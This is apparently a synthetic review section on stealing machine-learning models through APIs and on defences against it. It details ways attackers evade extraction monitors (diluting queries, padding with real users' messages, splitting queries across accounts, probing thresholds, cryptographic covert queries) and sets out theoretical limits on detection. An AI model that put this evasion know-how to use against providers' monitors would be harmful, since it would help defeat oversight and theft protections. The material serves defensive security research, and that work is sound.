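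It is unclear which threshold produced these results, because the main text gives 0.25 and the appendix gives 0.5. The same uncertainty applies to the copies that VarDetect interrupted. Pal and colleagues note that a provider can lower the threshold to force more dilution, but at 0.25 VarDetect also flagged a legitimate client with unseen classes on two of the three models. A longer queue might be a better way to force more dilution, because legitimate clients' scores vary less over 500 queries than over 100, which allows a lower threshold.

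Counting queries may also exaggerate how much dilution burdens the attacker, because the cover queries can help train the copy. They are genuine pictures from the victim's domain, and the victim labels each one. Even the few real pictures that begin a perturbation attack were probably enough to train a fairly accurate copy of the clothing model. An attacker with tens of thousands of different clothing pictures could train on the victim's labels for those and leave out the attack queries. An attacker with only a few would have to send the same pictures repeatedly, which a detector that counts near-duplicates should flag. Running such a detector alongside VarDetect would therefore make dilution harder than running VarDetect alone.

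### Disguising the images themselves

Pal and colleagues' second attacker has full access to VarDetect's encoder and its training targets, which is far more knowledge than a real attacker is likely to get. This attacker alters each image so that its code moves towards the codes of the confidential training images. The attack failed at every setting the researchers tried, and VarDetect still flagged the altered images at a threshold of 0.25.

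This failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment used only one optimisation method and one data set of handwritten digits. The failure is also surprising, since small changes to an image can usually change a neural network's output a lot, and a different method might have succeeded. Because the attempt failed, the experiment never tested whether the altered images could still help train the copy.

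SEAT's adversarially trained encoder is meant to resist this kind of disguise. Zhang and colleagues report that SEAT raises the cost of extraction by a factor of 3.8 to 16, even for adaptive attackers. This range should not apply to an attacker who sends unrelated photographs, because that attacker has no near-duplicates to hide.

### Choosing text queries that resemble normal traffic

Liu and colleagues tested their MMD detector against an attacker who tries to make the attack queries more like past benign traffic. They adapted MeaeQ, an attack that picks relevant Wikipedia sentences as queries, and aimed it at a classifier of film reviews. One variant penalises queries that raise the MMD, and the other picks queries closer to where benign queries lie.

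| Attack | Detected at a 5% share | Detected at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty on MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Closer to benign queries | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Neither variant gave the attacker a good trade-off. Guessing is right about 50% of the time on this two-class task, so the copies lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. The detection rate fell only when the attack made up 5% of the traffic, and that fall may be partly chance. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in a single run of the main experiments, the detector missed only seven more windows with the first variant than with the original attack, and three more with the second. In the main experiments, the detector also caught the original attack on this classifier in 94.7% of windows at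 a 5% share, about 11 points above the 84% measured here.

The copy probably lost quality because Liu and colleagues' attacker was choosing among Wikipedia sentences, and looking more like benign traffic may have meant giving up the more informative ones. Normal queries to this classifier are film reviews, which should make better training data than encyclopaedia text. An attacker who imitated normal traffic well would send film reviews, and the copy ought to improve. The experiment therefore shows the loss of quality for an attacker who lacks suitable text, but film reviews are easy to find. Liu and colleagues call their test representative but not exhaustive, and say that stronger attackers could match benign traffic more closely while preserving the quality of the copy.

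### What a hidden campaign can teach a copy

Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives the most detailed measurements of how much attackers lose by hiding. Khilar replayed chat logs with simulated attackers spread over 50 accounts and measured, for each way of hiding, how much the collected answers improved SmolLM2-360M, the small model from the earlier tests, at school maths problems.

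In the simplest evasion, the attacker replaced half of the campaign's maths questions with ordinary messages from real users. In the development weeks, this cut the detection rate of the two-scale monitor, which scores a group of accounts for a shared topic, from 85% to between 21% and 24%. In the 17 later weeks, the monitor detected none of these campaigns. Hollowed selection, the version that scales every account's vector to the same length, still detected 50% to 57% of them in the later weeks, and 89% with another sentence encoder.

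The chess example from the previous section shows why the two versions differ. Each of the three attackers differed from normal traffic by (0, 2). If half of their messages were padding, this difference would shrink to about (0, 1), and the dot products between attackers would fall to about a quarter of their original size. But the vectors would still point in the same direction, so scaling them to the same length would restore the pattern, apart from random variation from the ordinary messages.

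Padding reduced what the copy learned, because the ordinary messages taught it nothing about maths. With 3,000 queries, the gain fell from 10.4 points to 7.6. Padding removed 48% of the gain with 1,000 queries and 24% with 10,000. An attacker would have to send twice as many queries in total to send as many useful ones as before.

Whether padding was worthwhile for the attacker depended on the monitor. Against the two-scale monitor, padding let the attacker go at least 16 weeks without an alarm in most runs on the later weeks. Against hollowed selection, the typical padded campaign set off an alarm in the first week, as an unpadded one did, and by then its copy had gained 5.6 points, compared with 8.8 without padding.

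Some evasions need no cover queries. Khilar found that rearranging a campaign's prompts cut the two-scale monitor's detection rate from 80% to 31%. Another arrangement led the first version of the monitor to flag a few expendable accounts and miss all the others, though hollowed selection resisted it. The attack described earlier, which grows slowly over the calibration weeks, also needs no cover queries, but the attacker must spend several weeks at low volume.

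#### Campaigns that evaded every detector

Two campaigns escaped every version of the monitor by closely resembling real users. The first consisted entirely of real users' messages, with a larger share of maths than normal. With 3,000 queries, its copy gained 2.2 points, 21% of the gain from the ordinary maths campaign. Real users' maths questions seem to be poor training data for copying a model.

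In the second, a language model rewrote useful maths problems in the style of real users' messages. A classifier could tell the rewrites from real messages almost every time, and only 7.9% passed as user-like. A campaign weighted towards the most convincing rewrites gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the ordinary campaign's gain, the most that any hidden campaign achieved. The 42% is imprecise because the test had only 400 problems. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers, and by the usual approximation the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. The result also comes from one small model, one benchmark and two training runs.

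Both campaigns ran short of prompts that were both useful and similar to a user's. The second had the equivalent of only 151 distinct rewrites, so sending more queries would mostly have repeated the same material. Khilar used a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might write better imitations.

Hiding did not make extraction less effective when the copy already had the skill. Padded campaigns and natural-looking prompts taught Qwen2.5-0.5B the expected answer format just as well as a maths data set did. The 42% limit therefore applies only to attackers who want to give a model an ability it lacks. A developer who already has a capable model and wants it to copy another model's style of answering might be able to hide without any loss.

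### Splitting the queries among accounts

Juuti and colleagues admit that an attacker with enough accounts can evade PRADA, because it analyses each client separately. Later simulations confirmed that splitting an attack between accounts greatly reduces PRADA's detection rate. The attacker sends the same queries in total and gets the same answers, so the copied model is no worse.

This makes the prices in the first table less reliable, because they assume that the attacker uses one account. In Papernot's attack on digits, the 14,274 cover queries would have cost about $7 at Google's minimum price in 2016. If enough extra accounts cost less than that, splitting the queries among accounts is cheaper than imitating a bell curve, and it doesn't require the images that Juuti and colleagues were unable to make.

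Other monitors that evaluate each account separately have the same weakness, and Khilar's monitor caught almost nothing. Yao and colleagues' test for linking accounts needs long query streams, so a careful attacker would keep each account's stream short.

The largest attackers don't seem to be short of accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported in 2026 that extraction campaigns had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider can make accounts harder to obtain, for instance by verifying customers' identities, and this may hinder evasion more than a better statistic computed for each account.

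### Why designers' own tests understate attackers

Detector designers usually start from an attack that their detector can catch and look for changes that might hide it, but a real attacker can switch to another attack. PRADA's designers had in mind attackers with few natural images, and an attacker with a large collection of photographs avoids the overhead they estimated. Similarly, the diluted attackers that VarDetect's designers tested mostly sent images that were easy to recognise as foreign. In tests by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, nearly all the attackers who sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model escaped detection in a 100-query window without trying to hide.

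Designers also have less reason than attackers to keep looking for a way to evade the detector. If an attempt fails, as the gradient-based attack on VarDetect did, the result supports their paper and they can stop there, whereas an attacker will try something else. Pal and colleagues cite a warning by Carlini and colleagues (2019) that defences tested only against known attacks can fail against simple adaptations.

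In some respects, these tests assume the attacker knows too much. Real attackers are unlikely to know the threshold, and almost none would have a copy of the detector's encoder. If the provider delays its response, they may not learn that they triggered an alarm. But this knowledge matters less when an attacker can evade the detector without it. For example, an attacker can send natural photographs past PRADA or split queries among accounts without knowing the threshold.

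Khilar also designed both the monitor and the attacks, but reported several evasions that worked. The slowly growing attack did more damage on the later weeks than Khilar had predicted. An independent team that could choose any attack within a fixed budget would provide stronger evidence. The detector would then be judged by the best copy the team obtained.

### Whether the price deters attackers

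The table compares the evasions by the number of queries the attacker sends for each query it would need without a monitor.

| Evasion | Effect on detection | Queries sent per query needed |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA, cover queries | Escapes, in simulation only | At least 4 to 11 |
| PRADA, many accounts | Escapes | 1 |
| VarDetect, diluted attack on the clothing model | Escapes | Between 6.67 and 20 |
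| VarDetect, diluted natural photographs on traffic signs | Escapes | Between 4 and 6.67 |
| MMD on text, benign-looking queries | From 84% to 70–78% at a 5% share | 1, but the copy is 9 points less accurate |
| Two-scale monitor, half padding | From 86% to 0% in the later weeks | About 2 |
| Hollowed selection, half padding | From 100% to 50–57% in the later weeks | About 2 |
| All of Khilar's detectors, maths questions in users' style | Escapes | More than 3 |

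The last figure comes from comparing the hidden campaign's gain of 4.4 points from 3,000 queries with the ordinary campaign's gain of 7.5 points from 1,000. The MMD row leaves out any extra queries needed to keep the attack's share at 5%. An attacker using cover queries in a single account would send 20 queries in total for each useful one, while an attacker hidden among other customers' traffic would need no extra queries.

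For small image classifiers, none of these prices is likely to deter anyone, because a model worth protecting is usually worth more. At Google's 2016 minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, the most expensive evasion of PRADA would take 109,990 queries and cost $55. An attack on the clothing model with 10,000 natural photographs reached 71.8% accuracy when no monitor was running. Mixing those queries with others until they made up only 5% of the total would require 200,000 queries and cost $100. At the limit of 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image service once had, the attacker could send them all in less than two hours.

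A limit on query volume would make the extra queries a bigger obstacle. If a provider allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, the same diluted attack would take 200 days from one account. The attacker could again open more accounts, so the delay depends on how hard accounts are to get.

Language models are more expensive to query, and the campaigns against them are much larger. Doubling the 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign that Anthropic reported would presumably cost a great deal. Supplying enough convincing prompts would be even harder, because Khilar's best hidden campaign ran out of them at a tiny fraction of that size. Together, the cost and the shortage of convincing prompts could well deter an attacker who has to write the prompts.

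An attacker who resells access to the model doesn't have this problem. The campaign that forwarded its customers' requests had a steady supply of real users' questions, and the customers may have paid for the queries. Khilar did not simulate such a relay. A relay's accounts might look different from ordinary ones if they mixed several customers' conversations or forwarded only the most valuable requests. If they did neither, the attacker could hide without using extra queries or losing quality.

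## How long a monitor must watch: results from statistics and cryptography

Experiments test particular monitors, whereas mathematical results can cover every possible monitor, including ones nobody has built. But these results depend on assumptions about how honest clients and attackers behave.

### The shortest possible wait

Suppose a monitor labels each week of a client's traffic as ordinary or unusual. On average, 10% of an honest client's weeks and 50% of an attacker's are unusual, and the provider knows both figures. The monitor can keep a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the client's record is for an attacker than for an honest client. The ratio starts at 1. An unusual week multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an ordinary week by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

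This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In its one-sided form, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/a, where a is the false alarm rate that the provider accepts. For a = 1%, the alarm goes off at 100. Any record that reaches 100 is at least 100 times as probable for an attacker as for an honest client. These records have a total probability of at most 100% for an attacker, so an honest client has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the monitor runs.

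The average wait depends on the relative entropy, D, which measures how far apart the two kinds of traffic are. It is the average amount that one week of an attack adds to the logarithm of the ratio. In the example, D = 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56 = 0.51. The logarithm has to reach ln 100 = 4.6, which takes about nine weeks:

average wait ≈ ln(1/a) / D.

The true average is slightly longer because the last week usually carries the ratio past the threshold rather than exactly to it. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that this kind of test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with the same error rates.

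Halving D doubles the wait, so an attacker gains time by imitating honest traffic more closely. The table shows how much time, assuming that honest clients still have an unusual week 10% of the time.

| Unusual weeks during the attack | D per week | Average wait, a = 1% | Average wait, a = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 9 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 30% | 0.15 | 30 weeks | 75 weeks |
| 20% | 0.044 | 104 weeks | 259 weeks |
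| 10% | 0 | No detection | No detection |

The last column uses a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, or about one false alarm per 100,000 honest customers. This stricter test takes only 2.5 times as long, which helps providers with many honest customers. The rows show how attackers benefit from narrowing the gap between their traffic and honest traffic. When the gap is small, D shrinks with its square, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait. If detection takes two years, it may be useless against an attacker who needs only two weeks.

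#### What a provider doesn't know

A real provider doesn't know the probabilities that the ratio requires. Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* instead compares each week's score with the scores of past weeks and multiplies the resulting evidence over time. With 320 past windows, one week can multiply the evidence by at most about 9.4. Two weeks give at most 88, so even the most obvious attack takes three weeks to reach 100, the level that triggers an alarm. By then the copy had gained 12.7 points at school maths, compared with 8.8 when a simpler monitor raised its alarm after one week. The simpler monitor allowed a 1% false alarm rate every week instead of 1% in total.

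Honest clients also differ from one another. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that when honest traffic may follow any of several distributions, the monitor must measure D from the one closest to the attack. Suppose one honest customer is a maths tutor who has an unusual week 40% of the time. The D between the tutor and the attacker in the first row is 0.02, and the average wait rises from nine weeks to about 226 weeks. One unusual customer therefore slows the detection of every attacker, unless the provider treats that customer separately.

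Real traffic also breaks the assumption that observations are independent, which Agrawal and colleagues name as a main limitation of their work. A client whose first three weeks are all unusual reaches a ratio of 125 and sets off the alarm. If weeks are independent, one honest client in 1,000 will do this. But a student with exams has several unusual weeks in a row, and if most unusual weeks come in such runs, several honest clients in 100 could set off the alarm. The drift in real traffic, which made fixed thresholds outdated in Khilar's tests, causes a similar problem by changing the 10% chance that an honest client's week is unusual.

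The formula also assumes that the attack starts in the first week. After ten ordinary weeks, the ratio has fallen to about 0.003, and an attack that starts then would take about 20 weeks to detect instead of nine. The provider could stop the ratio from falling below 1, but then the false alarm rate would no longer hold for the whole life of the account.

### Attacks that look exactly like honest groups

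When D is zero, watching longer doesn't help. Khilar also shows that if some honest group behaves exactly like an attack in a share p of weeks, a test with weekly false alarm rate a can detect at most a/p of attacks.

Suppose the monitor's false-alarm rate is capped at a = 1% and the honest group appears in p = 5% of weeks. Out of 1,000 weeks without an attack, 50 contain the group, and the monitor is allowed ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 50 weeks, the monitor flags the group only 20% of the time. Because a week with an attack looks the same as a week with the group, the monitor detects at most 20% of attacks. If such a group appears every week, the limit falls to 1%, and the monitor catches attacks no more often than it raises false alarms.

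The limit applies to one decision about one week, so an attack that continues can still be detected. If the honest group appeared independently each week, it would appear in two consecutive weeks only 0.25% of the time. A provider could then raise an alarm whenever the pattern lasted two weeks and stay well within the 1% limit. This fails if the honest group is a customer who runs the same maths benchmark on the model every week, because that pattern lasts as long as an attack does.

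Attack traffic seldom matches honest traffic exactly. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible tests, between the attack's chance of raising an alarm and the honest group's. The limit then becomes a/p + δ, so with δ = 0.1 the monitor in the example could detect up to 30% of attacks instead of 20%. Most imitations, such as Khilar's rewritten maths problems, are far from exact, though a relay that forwards its customers' requests unchanged might come much closer.

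How closely an attacker matches a benchmark customer depends on what the monitor records. The two may send the same questions at the same rate but pay in different ways or connect from different places. The limit holds for a monitor that records only queries, and a provider can avoid it by also collecting information on which the two differ.

### How many useful queries an attacker can hide

An attacker can also stay near the normal mix of queries and send only slightly more of the useful ones than an honest client would. The number of extra useful queries it can hide grows with the square root of the traffic. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a similar limit for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender who hides a message in background noise can transmit at most on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If the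 sender tries to transmit more, then as n grows, either the eavesdropper detects the signal or the recipient can't read it reliably.

To avoid detection, the sender has to weaken the signal as the transmission gets longer, because a steady signal adds up faster than random variation does. In a transmission four times as long, the signal adds up to four times as much, but the random variation in the noise only doubles.

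In model extraction, honest traffic plays the part of the noise. Suppose a share p of honest queries would be useful for training a copy, and the attacker raises this share to c. Khilar shows that the attack hardest to detect uses the same kinds of queries as real users and changes only how often the useful ones appear. Its relative entropy per query is

D = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)),

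which is about (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) when c is close to p. Over n queries, the evidence adds up to nD. An attacker who keeps this below ln(1/a) can send at most

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/a))

useful queries beyond the pn that honest clients would have sent.

In Khilar's chat logs, 1.48% of queries were useful in this sense. An attacker who sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680. An honest client's 19,680 queries would include about 291 useful ones, and at a = 1% the formula allows about 51 more. That excess is three times the standard deviation of the honest count, about the size of a rare natural fluctuation. In 48 weeks, the attacker could hide 103 extra useful queries, only twice as many as in twelve.

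#### Why the real limit is higher

The figure of 51 describes what an attacker could hide from the best possible monitor. It assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch and exactly how often honest clients send useful queries, and that queries are independent. Khilar's simulated attacks greatly exceeded this figure. In one that evaded every version of the monitor tested, half of the queries were real users' maths questions. A provider that knew which accounts to watch could have detected that attack after three or four queries, according to the formula for D.

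Without that knowledge, the attacker can make whole accounts look like honest users who often ask about maths. Khilar calculates that among 100,000 accounts, of which 0.25% are such users, an attacker could hide only about 14 accounts for twelve weeks, assuming that the provider can classify every account correctly. At the simulated attackers' rate of about 33 messages a week each, those accounts could send around 5,500 queries in total. On a service for schools, where such users might make up 10% of accounts, the limit would be about 92 accounts.

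Real queries are not independent either, because people ask several questions in a row about one subject. If useful queries come in runs of ten, an honest client's count varies about three times as much, and an attacker can hide about 160 extra queries instead of 51.

Uncertainty about p weakens detection more, because the number of useful queries an attacker can hide then grows in proportion to traffic rather than to its square root. Suppose the honest share changes between seasons, and the provider has to accept anything from 1.48% to 1.98%. The attacker can then send an extra half a percentage point of useful queries without looking unusual, which is 98 in 19,680 queries and 984 in ten times as many. In radio research, Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024) likewise note in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* that the square-root law may fail when the eavesdropper is unsure of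 the noise distribution. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that in some models of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking data, hidden content can also grow in proportion to the length of the data.

### Queries disguised by cryptography

The statistical limits hold even for monitors with unlimited computing power. Real monitors have to run in a reasonable time, and a client can use cryptography to exploit this. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) defines covert learning, in which a client learns a function from its queries while an efficient observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than it could from random labelled examples. In the simplest case, the client is learning a parity function, which reports whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and some of the answers are wrong. The client first requests the answers to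 some random inputs. It then adds a secret combination of those inputs and a little random noise to the query it wants to ask, which makes the query look like random bits. The answer to the disguised query is roughly the real answer plus the answers to the inputs in the combination, and the client subtracts those, which it already has.

This method's security depends on learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding the hidden bits from random examples alone, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Under a stronger version of this assumption, Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees whose size is at most polynomial in the number of inputs. They argue that such attacks could get past monitors like PRADA and the one by Kesarwani and colleagues. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational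 Defenses* (2023) turns this into a general limit on monitors that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If such a monitor is efficient and lets honest clients use the model freely, it can't stop every extraction attack unless the LPN assumption is false.

These results don't settle the question for large neural networks, because small decision trees generally can't compute the same functions. The main construction uses inputs made of independent random bits. Real customers send photographs and sentences, in which neighbouring pixels and words depend on one another, so a filter could reject the disguised queries as noise without affecting those customers. Karchmer extends the attack to inputs whose features are independent but not evenly distributed, though only for models that depend on very few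 features. Covert learning is useful only when random examples are not enough to learn the model. Attackers have copied image classifiers using ordinary, unaltered photographs, so they may have little need for cryptography.

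## What a provider can do about a flagged client

When a monitor flags a client, the provider can block the account, give the client slower or worse answers, or return wrong answers on purpose. These options differ in how much they hinder an attacker, how much they hurt an honest client flagged by mistake, and how much they reveal about the detector.

### Blocking the account

Blocking the account is simple and stops all further answers to it. Juuti and colleagues expect this to work well for a model that runs on one customer's device, because that customer has no second account to switch to. On a public API, the attacker can open another account and still has every answer received before the alarm. In Pal and colleagues' tests, those answers were sometimes enough to make a fairly accurate copy.

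A block also helps the attacker find the detection threshold. On the clothing model, VarDetect missed attackers when attack queries made up 5% of the stream and caught them at 15%. An attacker could open five accounts with attack queries making up 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% of their streams, then use the highest share that didn't get an account blocked. With 1,000 queries per account, this would cost $2.50 in total at Google's minimum price in 2016. A provider can make the attacker's test less precise by waiting a random number of queries before closing an account, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the attacker collects more answers in the meantime.

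Blocking an honest client cuts it off from the service completely. This could happen often, because honest clients may far outnumber attackers among flagged accounts (22 to one in the earlier example). But a blocked client notices and can complain.

### Making suspicious clients compute more

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making each client solve a puzzle before receiving an answer. The provider sends a string, and the client has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zero bits. The client can only do this by trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single hash.

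The provider sets k by estimating how much the client has learned. It trains many models, called teachers, on its own data (250 of them for handwritten digits) and lets them vote on every query. A method from privacy research called PATE adds random noise to the votes. The cost of answering a query depends on the chance that the noise changes the winner, which is

½ Σ erfc((n₁ − nᵢ) / 2σ).

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for another class, and σ is the scale of the noise. The function erfc is 1 at zero and falls quickly towards 0 as its input grows. If σ is 10 and 240 teachers vote for "7" and 10 for "1", the chance is practically zero. If the votes split 100, 90 and 60, it is about 24%. Teachers tend to agree on a clear digit and disagree on a holiday photograph, so the photograph has a higher privacy cost.

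The provider adds up each client's costs and compares the total with that of a typical honest client after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. The table shows how many seconds it took to get all the answers, without and with the puzzles.

| Client | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, images from the victim's domain | 74 → 84 | 833 → 859 | 148 → 182 |
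| Attacker, natural images from another domain | 74 → 21,283 | 833 → 33,413 | 148 → 23,921 |
| Attacker, perturbed copies of real images | 74 → 91 | 833 → 6,424 | 148 → 200 |
| Attacker, images from the victim's domain | 59 → 67 | 278 → 286 | 132 → 163 |

The clients in the first three rows sent 10,000, 24,000 and 9,000 queries, and the attacker in the last row sent 8,000 to each model.

The puzzles slowed attackers who used foreign photographs by a factor of 40 to 289, but 21,283 seconds is less than six hours. A larger attack on CIFAR-10 used 30,000 queries, took almost 24 hours and produced a copy that was 87.8% accurate. An attacker who wants a valuable model can probably run a computer for a day, and faster or additional machines would shorten that time.

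The attacker with images from the victim's domain paid no more than an honest client and got the best copies, which were 91.7% to 99.5% accurate. The perturbation attacker on digits also paid little. Its copy was only 81.4% accurate, but Papernot's attack on MetaMind's model succeeded with a substitute about as accurate.

Splitting the queries among accounts should also reduce the time an attacker spends on puzzles. That time grows exponentially with each account's excess cost, so many accounts with a small excess would need much less time in total than one account with a large excess. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to solve puzzles in every account. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to prevent the saving, but have not tested this.

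An honest client flagged by mistake still gets correct answers, but later. A customer who sent unfamiliar images to the digit model would wait about two seconds longer per query on average. That hardly matters for an overnight job but would annoy the users of a phone app. The puzzles also use electricity, and customers with slow computers wait longest. Clients can roughly estimate their own score from the difficulty of each puzzle. In the paper's tests, though, attackers who used such knowledge to choose queries with easier puzzles mostly ended up with worse copies of the model.

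### Adding noise as a client explores more

Some APIs offer encoders, models that return embeddings instead of labels, and customers train their own small classifiers on the embeddings. Encoders are easy to copy because each answer contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, used 200,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on 1.2 million images. A clothing classifier built on the copy was 90.5% accurate, compared with 91.9% for one built on the original. They found existing defences, including proof of work, inadequate for encoders, which return no labels and reveal more per answer.

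*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence for encoders. It assumes that an honest customer needs embeddings for one task, such as recognising clothes, while an attacker wants embeddings from across the whole embedding space. The provider hashes embeddings into 4,096 buckets, so that similar ones land in the same bucket, and records the share of buckets each client has reached. Typical single tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000.

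The provider then adds random noise to the client's embeddings, with standard deviation

σ = λ(exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1).

With the chosen settings (λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1, β = 0.8), the noise level σ is 0.0002 for a client that has covered 30% of the space, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. Customers' classifiers do no better than guessing once σ reaches about 0.5, so the noise barely affects a client with one task but makes the answers useless to one that has explored most of the space.

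To stop attackers from pooling answers from several accounts, the provider also changes each account's embeddings differently, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers or rescaling them. A classifier trained on one account's embeddings works as well as before. An attacker with two accounts has to send some of the same images through both to learn how to convert one account's embeddings into the other's.

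Honest users lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, their accuracy went from 90.41% to 90.24%. On the same task, the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries fell from 68.1% to 12.0%, close to guessing. Using two accounts with 50,000 queries each raised the copy's accuracy to 39.6%, but using six accounts with about 16,700 each raised it to only 26.6%, because the attacker used 10,000 queries per account for the conversion. That number is fixed, so an attacker with a much larger query budget would use a smaller share of it for the conversion.

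A careful attacker could also do better than 12.0% with one account. With only 50,000 queries, the copy scored 35.7%, because its training data contained less noise. An attacker who noticed the noise would stop early. If the provider draws new noise for each answer, an attacker can detect the noise by sending the same image twice, and the difference between the two answers roughly shows the client's coverage.

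The honest users in these tests each worked on a single small data set. A photo-sharing service that sends its customers' pictures of many different subjects could cover as much of the space as an attacker, and its results would get worse without explanation. Dubiński and colleagues set the penalty at 80% coverage partly to allow for complex tasks. They also list penalties that leave the answers unchanged, such as higher fees, delays and required disk space.

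### Returning wrong answers

A provider can mislead a flagged client with wrong answers, so that an attacker keeps paying for queries that make the copied model worse. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class, which might make the attacker think a query has crossed a class boundary. They did not test this. It would fail for a model with only two classes, because the second most likely class is always the opposite of the real answer, and an attacker who noticed could reverse every label.

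#### Poisoning the probabilities

In 2020, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who also designed Knockoff Nets, proposed prediction poisoning. The provider mixes the true probabilities f(x) with a misleading set η:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + αη.

It chooses η so that training on y′ moves the copy's weights in a direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would give. Suppose the victim gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, and η puts all its probability on fox. With α = 0.3, the client receives 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37. The top label is still dog, so an attacker who keeps only the top label is unaffected. Once α exceeds 0.375, the top label changes to fox, and honest clients then get a wrong answer too.

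All methods that alter the probabilities but keep the top label share this weakness, as *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also notes. Many attackers gain little from probabilities anyway. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments, receiving probabilities instead of labels raised the copy's agreement with the original model by at most 3 points. Probabilities matter much more for simple models such as logistic regression.

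#### Adaptive misinformation

In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) propose a defense that misleads only clients whose queries look unlike the victim model's training data. It identifies these queries by the victim's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. The victim is usually confident about images like its training data and unsure about others. The provider increases this difference by training the victim to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes on images from an outside collection.

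If the confidence is below a threshold, a second model answers instead, trained to give the correct class as little probability as possible. Near the threshold, the provider blends the two models' answers. Because the second model's answers are unrelated to the victim's, they reveal less than a poisoned mixture does. On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, the copy was 63.6% accurate with prediction poisoning and 14.3% with adaptive misinformation, while the victim was about 91% accurate under either defence. Prediction poisoning is also far slower because it needs several gradient calculations for each answer.

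Like Atli and colleagues' filter, the method checks each query separately, so extra accounts don't help the attacker, but it also misleads honest clients whose queries look odd. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that honest users lose less than 0.5% accuracy, but they measured this on images from the victim's own domain. A clinic with an unusual camera might get much worse results from an eye-disease model, because the method would replace low-confidence diagnoses with wrong ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi mention that other systems use the same low-confidence signal to pass difficult cases to a person.

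#### Random labels for a whole account

*D-ADD* combines a stateful monitor with random labels. For each class, the provider stores the mean and covariance of the features of the training images. It keeps each account's latest 16 or 32 queries, groups them by predicted class and measures how far each group is from the training images of that class. If features were single numbers, this distance would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For training images with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an honest group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 would score 0.29, and an attacker's group with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 10. The provider averages the scores, weighted by the number of queries in each class. When the average exceeds the threshold, the client gets a random label.

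This also works when the API returns only labels, because the label itself is wrong. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the victim and the copies. One attacker sent natural images and received probabilities, while the other sent generated images and received only labels.

| Victim model | Victim, without → with D-ADD | Natural images: no defence | Natural images: adaptive misinformation | Natural images: D-ADD | Labels only: no defence | Labels only: D-ADD |
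|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.25 → 98.97 | 97.2 | 83.5 | 10.2 | 98.0 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27 → 94.27 | 87.1 | 77.2 | 12.4 | 89.0 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53 → 74.16 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 3.2 | 68.7 | 2.9 |
| Flowers | 88.75 → 88.75 | 82.4 | 27.2 | 6.9 | 67.1 | 5.6 |

The copies are barely better than guessing. Adaptive misinformation did much worse in this comparison and made no useful difference on CIFAR-100. The text of *D-ADD* says the victim model loses under 0.1% accuracy, but the table shows losses of 0.28 points on digits and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

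The attack still performed poorly when the attacker mixed in genuine images. A copy trained on 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images and a much larger number of CIFAR-100 images was 27.5% accurate, while a copy trained on the 5,000 genuine images alone reached 70.5%. Random labels therefore give the attacker a reason to send only suitable images, which do not raise an alarm.

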